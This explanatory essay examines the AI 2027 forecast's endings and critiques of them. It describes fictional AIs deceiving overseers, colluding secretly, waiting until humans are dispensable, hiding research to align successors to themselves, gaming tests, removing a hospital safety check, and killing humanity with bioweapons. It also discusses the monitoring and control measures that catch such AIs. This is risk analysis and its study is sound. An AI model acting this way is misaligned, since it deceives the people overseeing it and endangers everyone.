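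Agent-5 convinces US commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and promises them a defence within months. The commanders are uneasy about taking people out of military decisions, but they do it out of fear. DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, makes the same argument in Beijing. The two AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against humans.

Both governments then set up special economic zones where AI plans production and most regulations don't apply. Robots build factories that build more robots, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. AI 2027 estimates that this robot economy could double in size in about a year even without outside help, compared with about twenty years for today's economy. One reference point for the estimate is a modern car factory, which produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is only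 a rough guide to how fast factories could copy themselves, since cars aren't factories.

In 2029, the two governments agree to end the arms race and replace both AIs with a single successor called Consensus-1. The AIs propose and design it together, supposedly so that it will want both countries to flourish. The deal looks much better than a war, and neither government has to trust the other because the replacement is gradual and internationally monitored. If one side cheated when the process was 30% complete, it would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already ran the new AI.

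The monitoring can confirm that both countries have installed Consensus-1, but not what its goals are. It serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it. By late 2029, leaders and managers are only pretending to do their jobs. Everyone knows that people would lose if the AIs turned on them, but people trust the AIs more with each week that this doesn't happen.

By early 2030, the robot economy has filled the special economic zones and much of the ocean, and the AI Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. A few months later, it decides that people are too much of an obstacle. It kills almost everyone with a biological weapon, and drones kill the few survivors.

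### Why the AI waits

About two and a half years pass between the loss of control and the killing. *AI 2027* explains that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed. At the end of 2027, people still have nuclear weapons and far more physical power than the AI, and it doesn't yet have an industrial base that can run without them. By waiting a few years to colonise space, it would lose only a tiny fraction of the resources it could eventually reach, while a failed coup might stop it for good.

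Lifland told Filan that the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing. He conceded that it may be a little odd for the AI to be so sure that people won't take back control, yet so unsure that it could survive without them. But these beliefs are compatible, because Agent-5 can gain political control just by giving advice, while becoming self-sufficient requires building a lot of factories, which takes time.

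Lifland also thinks there is a less than 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone after taking over, although he says many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive would slow the AI's construction only slightly, so it might spare them even if it cared about them very little. But it might also kill them because they were in the way or posed a small risk. If he is right, people might survive a takeover with no say in what happened next, so the scenario's account of how they lose control could be correct even if its final scene is wrong.

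### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts off the shared memory that links the copies of Agent-4, so they have to write to each other in English. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise. They isolate earlier versions of Agent-4 and question each one about its research. The versions can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to understand the inner workings of AIs, and had hidden this so that it could align its successor to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

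The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English, so the researchers can read its thoughts and would quickly notice any plotting. It is still misaligned because its training is largely the same, and it speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by then. The researchers try many training methods and read the resulting models' thoughts to see what went wrong. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and still readable. Slowing down also shrinks OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. To protect that lead, the president arranges in November 2027 for OpenBrain to buy most of the computing power of five American competitors, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. By December DeepCent's AI is about as capable as OpenBrain's anyway, but OpenBrain has five times as much computing power.

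From then on, the two endings are similar. In both, AIs advise the president, run the factories, help build up the military and negotiate a US–China deal to create a joint successor AI. The scenario describes the job losses of 2028 in almost the same words in each ending. People hand over most decisions either way, and the main difference is whether they have aligned the American AI first.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's researchers can't be certain that they have aligned their AI. It becomes superintelligent in April 2028, but AIs wrote most of the tests and arguments for its safety. The researchers know that if they have made a mistake, they won't find out until it is too late. China's AI is misaligned, as it is in the race ending, and it betrays the Chinese government in exchange for a share of the resources in space.

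The Oversight Committee, now 10 to 20 technology executives and government officials including the president, ends up controlling the superintelligence. A few of these people fantasise about taking over the world. Some hold back because they fear their allies or the AIs would betray them. Members can also read each other's conversations with the AI, which reasons in English and so can't easily hide a secret loyalty. The committee keeps the 2028 election fair, partly because its members worry about whistleblowers. Most people live well afterwards, but by 2030 nearly everything depends on the few people who control the AIs, and countries are joining a world government under obvious US control.

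*AI 2027* says that this ending is not a recommendation, although it considers slowing down the better choice. Lifland doesn't consider the ending robust either, and told Filan that in it "we barely got by". OpenBrain has only a few months to solve alignment and happens to succeed.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, describes what the group would recommend instead. In that scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 to a slowdown that each can verify, all AI research becomes public, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, about ten years later than it otherwise would have. Larsen told Axios that the aim is to spread the change over "maybe a decade or so" instead of the one year it is currently on track to take.

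## Is this takeover sudden or gradual, and which steps do critics doubt?

The race ending combines a slow loss of control with a sudden massacre. People give Agent-5 more and more authority from late 2027, and in mid-2030 its successor kills them. Researchers often treat slow and sudden AI catastrophes as separate dangers that call for different precautions, and most objections to the scenario apply to only one part of it.

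### Slow and sudden catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) defines *decisive risk* as the possibility that a superintelligence abruptly kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. *Accumulative risk* is the possibility that smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040 that doesn't depend on an AI wanting to rule the world. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, countries are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts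 grow into larger wars.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a crisis in one region can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. This reply explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent, and the world recovered from the pandemic.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow loss of control that doesn't require society to collapse. It argues that governments and companies serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the US, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so most companies have to hire people and sell to them. A government that treats its citizens badly enough risks its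 soldiers refusing orders. If AIs do the work, generate the tax revenue and run the police, these pressures largely disappear. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they depend less on taxing their citizens and can ignore them more.

Nobody has to plan any of this. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they rely for their income on a state that no longer needs them. This could happen even if every AI does what its operator asks, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AIs isn't enough.

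The comparison with oil states supports a loss of political influence much better than it supports extinction, which the paper also considers plausible. Those states still need human soldiers and officials, and some keep their citizens comfortable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, identifies another assumption, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This is reasonable to question, since a process that takes decades leaves time for a war, a depression or an election to interrupt it.

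### Where the race ending fits

The same critique lists AI 2027 among the conventional accounts in which AIs rapidly seize control. That description fits the scenario's ending well, but not the two years before it.

| | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment | Race ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Many AI systems doing separate harm | Institutions that no longer need people | One misaligned AI with a plan |
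| How people lose control | Society breaks down | They hand over work and decisions | They hand over work and decisions |
| Economy in the meantime | In crisis | Possibly thriving | Booming |
| Final event | A shock that society can't absorb | None required | A deliberate attack |

The race ending has a lot in common with gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues also describe politicians who formally make the decisions but increasingly ask AIs which laws to pass and how to write them. Unlike those AIs, Agent-5 slants its advice to serve its own goals. The race ending isn't accumulative in Kasirzadeh's sense, because society gets richer and better run until shortly before the end.

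In the slowdown ending, the American AI is aligned and people hand over most decisions to it anyway, so the handover doesn't depend on a scheming AI like Agent-5. But the Oversight Committee can still tell its AI to stop. Most people have lost power to a small group of people, which is bad but easier to reverse than losing it to a superintelligence. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the committee's control would last. Their argument relies heavily on competition, though, and in this ending the US has few serious rivals left by 2030.

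It is also doubtful that Agent-5 could take over if nobody gave it authority. In AI 2027, people would probably defeat a coup attempted at the end of 2027. In a later scenario from the same group, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two misaligned AIs already control weapons in several countries, partly because governments handed the weapons over. The AIs still estimate only a 10% chance of a successful takeover, and much of that depends on turning people against each other. This estimate is fictional, but it suggests that the group doesn't think superhuman intelligence would be enough for a takeover at that stage. A much more capable AI with its own factories might not need anyone's permission, but in AI 2027 the AI gets its factories because people give it authority.

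### Why Kokotajlo dates the catastrophe early

Kokotajlo had argued for years that the important date is the point of no return, rather than the day of the visible disaster. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he defines this point as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. It could come years before AI transforms the economy or anyone deploys a superhuman system. He made this distinction because people were using forecasts of AI progress to plan their careers, and a plan that takes fifteen years to have an effect is useless if the outcome is settled in ten.

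By this measure, the catastrophe in the race ending happens around December 2027, when life is still improving for most people. A government that waited for deaths or obvious sabotage would act more than two years too late.

A single date works better for AI 2027 than for gradual disempowerment. Kokotajlo acknowledges in the essay that influence might not disappear in one day. If it declines over decades, any date is somewhat arbitrary. AI 2027 can name a month because one agent quickly goes from easy to switch off to very hard to switch off.

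### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* through the Knight First Amendment Institute in the same month as AI 2027. They expect AI to change the world greatly but over decades, roughly as electricity did. In a later guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI helps or harms people when someone puts it to use, which gives companies and governments many opportunities to intervene. Better technology doesn't remove the obstacles to using it. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. They also think people can control AIs without aligning them, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

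Slow adoption is a weaker objection to the first part of the handover, in which Agent-5 advises the leaders of one company, then some politicians, officials and generals. Asking an AI for advice requires no new infrastructure, and many people in such jobs already do it. Slow adoption is a stronger objection to what happens in 2028, when armies take people out of military decisions and robot factories spread across special economic zones. If those steps took ten years, Agent-5 would depend on people for much longer, and people would have more time to discover what it was doing.

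Narayanan and Kapoor also note that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate" but that most of his predictions about its social effects got even the direction wrong, as he has conceded. His prediction of a handover depends on how people and institutions will behave, so his technical record does little to support it.

The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes the claims that advanced AI will be adopted slowly and that control without alignment is enough. In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned, and that today's AIs shouldn't have autonomous control over data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. They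 also agree that an AI able to do virtually everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. They still disagree about control. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect control methods that work on weaker AIs to fail as AIs become more and more superhuman.

If everyone kept to the rule about critical systems, the race ending couldn't happen as written. But AI 2027 says in a footnote that handing over important decisions might make sense once rigorous evidence shows that the AIs are aligned or under adequate control. The officials in the race ending believe they have such evidence. So the rule depends on people being able to tell good evidence from bad, at a time when AIs produce much of it and waiting has serious downsides.

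### Better defences

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, mainly objects to the last step. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. This is hard to reconcile with a world that has cured cancer and ageing by 2029.

In the scenario, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms until a chemical spray triggers them. Buterin estimates that better ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut airborne transmission fourfold, rapid testing and quarantine threefold, and a modest boost to people's immune systems 1.5-fold. Together, these measures could cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so this would bring the number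 down to one or less and outbreaks would die out. Sensors that detect unfamiliar genetic sequences could also reveal a silent infection early.

The multiplication assumes that the measures don't overlap, and an AI could design a weapon to get around them. But Buterin's argument doesn't require perfect defences, because an AI already in a powerful position might be deterred by a good chance of an attack even partly failing. He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. He expects defenders to win against hackers once AI can find the bugs in software before its release, and he wants people to have their own AIs to analyse what a more powerful one tells them.

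Buterin says all this depends on three conditions. Consensus-1 must not control local security everywhere, be able to hack everyone's defences at once, or control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. In the race ending, all three are doubtful by 2030. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2025) replied that humanity in that ending never learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The only AIs able to build the defences are misaligned, and they would avoid building any that could stop them.

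Tom Davidson, who has studied bottlenecks to an intelligence explosion, asked in the same discussion whether the AIs could do this undetected. He suggested that OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for 50 of their own. If the AI had left out a great idea that the experts included, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo thought the AI could fund plenty of impressive projects while neglecting the few that mattered, and that people would never agree on whether the omission was sinister. He accepted that the test might have a substantial effect if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI and insisted on the test, but he expects the company's leaders to trust the AI by then.

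Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be "a lot less... clean" than the scenario, which he said the authors were under pressure to keep short and simple. He could imagine a messy war instead of a single biological attack. Buterin's argument therefore seriously weakens the final scene. It is a weaker objection to the loss of control, unless people build independent defences before they start to trust the AI.

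### Several rival AIs

Buterin and Kokotajlo both worry about a world with a single dominant AI. Buterin wants capable AI spread widely enough that no one gets far ahead. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but only if at least one of them had an aligned AI. He thinks that is unlikely, because he expects the extra work of aligning an AI to take more than three months. Davidson was less worried about falling behind, because he thought a takeover would require years of physical construction.

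*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes such a race. OpenBrain leads two American rivals by only one month. Competition makes the companies release powerful AIs early, and one of these AIs causes the deaths of four intensive-care patients by removing a safety check from hospital software. The deaths make the public and the government more alert. One rival, Elaris Labs, builds an aligned AI called Elara-3. When evidence emerges against Agent-4, the government has the two AIs test each other, then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

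Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It forms an alliance with China's misaligned AI, leaks itself onto the internet and offers its services to governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen accept, including Russia, India and Brazil. After an Iranian drone attack on a data centre brings the world close to war, the AIs negotiate. The two misaligned AIs leave Earth alone and get three quarters of the rest of the universe, and Elara-3 gets the remaining quarter on behalf of the US and its allies.

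People survive in this version because one company succeeded at alignment. The scenario's lead author admits he is more optimistic about that than the rest of the team. He also thinks the deal could plausibly have failed. The AIs would then have attempted a takeover and started a world war. Kokotajlo found the story a bit too fast and too optimistic, but liked its treatment of Agent-4. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people shut it down, which he called a flaw.

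If none of the rivals is aligned, competition may not help much. The researcher Lukas Finnveden argued in a comment on Kokotajlo's post that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter suggested that one of them might do better by siding with humanity, which could offer it, say, 80% of all future resources instead of a third. But people couldn't force a superintelligence to keep the agreement. Finnveden agreed that the outcome isn't certain, but doubted that humanity would make a credible offer of that size. Rival companies also train their AIs with similar methods and data, so their AIs may well go wrong in similar ways.

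Guive Assadi expects restraint for a different reason. He argues that AIs which own property and trade with each other would keep human property rights too, because seizing what people own would undermine a system the AIs themselves rely on. This is plausible while AIs need the same courts and contracts as people, but weaker if they can build their own way of enforcing agreements, as they do with Consensus-1 in both of the AI Futures Project's stories. They could then protect one another's property but not people's, much as human societies have often secured property rights for some groups and not others.

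### Are the AIs likely to be hostile?

All these replies assume that the most capable AIs are misaligned. In his November debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil was more hopeful about how future AIs would treat people, because current ones mostly behave well. That behaviour is real evidence, and better than anyone had in 2021. But in the race ending, Agent-5 also behaves well until it no longer needs people, so good behaviour from AIs still under human control can't rule that ending out.

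Evidence from real systems is mixed. Developers, including OpenAI, have published cases of their own AIs misbehaving, which show that training can still produce AIs that break rules to finish a task. Both sides of the joint statement in Asterisk expect AIs to stay misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests don't detect. But an AI that cheats to finish a task doesn't necessarily have long-term plans, and AI 2027 portrays Agent-3 as dishonest but not a schemer. Good test results are also hard to interpret, because a capable schemer would try not to cheat in a test.

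Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AIs on human feedback, has publicly given substantial odds of an AI takeover. He worries that training rewards AIs for scoring well rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading. Kulveit and colleagues recount that in 2019 Christiano expected a slow catastrophe and thought a sudden loss of control was unlikely. He expected AI to get better and better at achieving whatever people could measure, while some systems learned to expand their own influence and might eventually cause a sudden breakdown.
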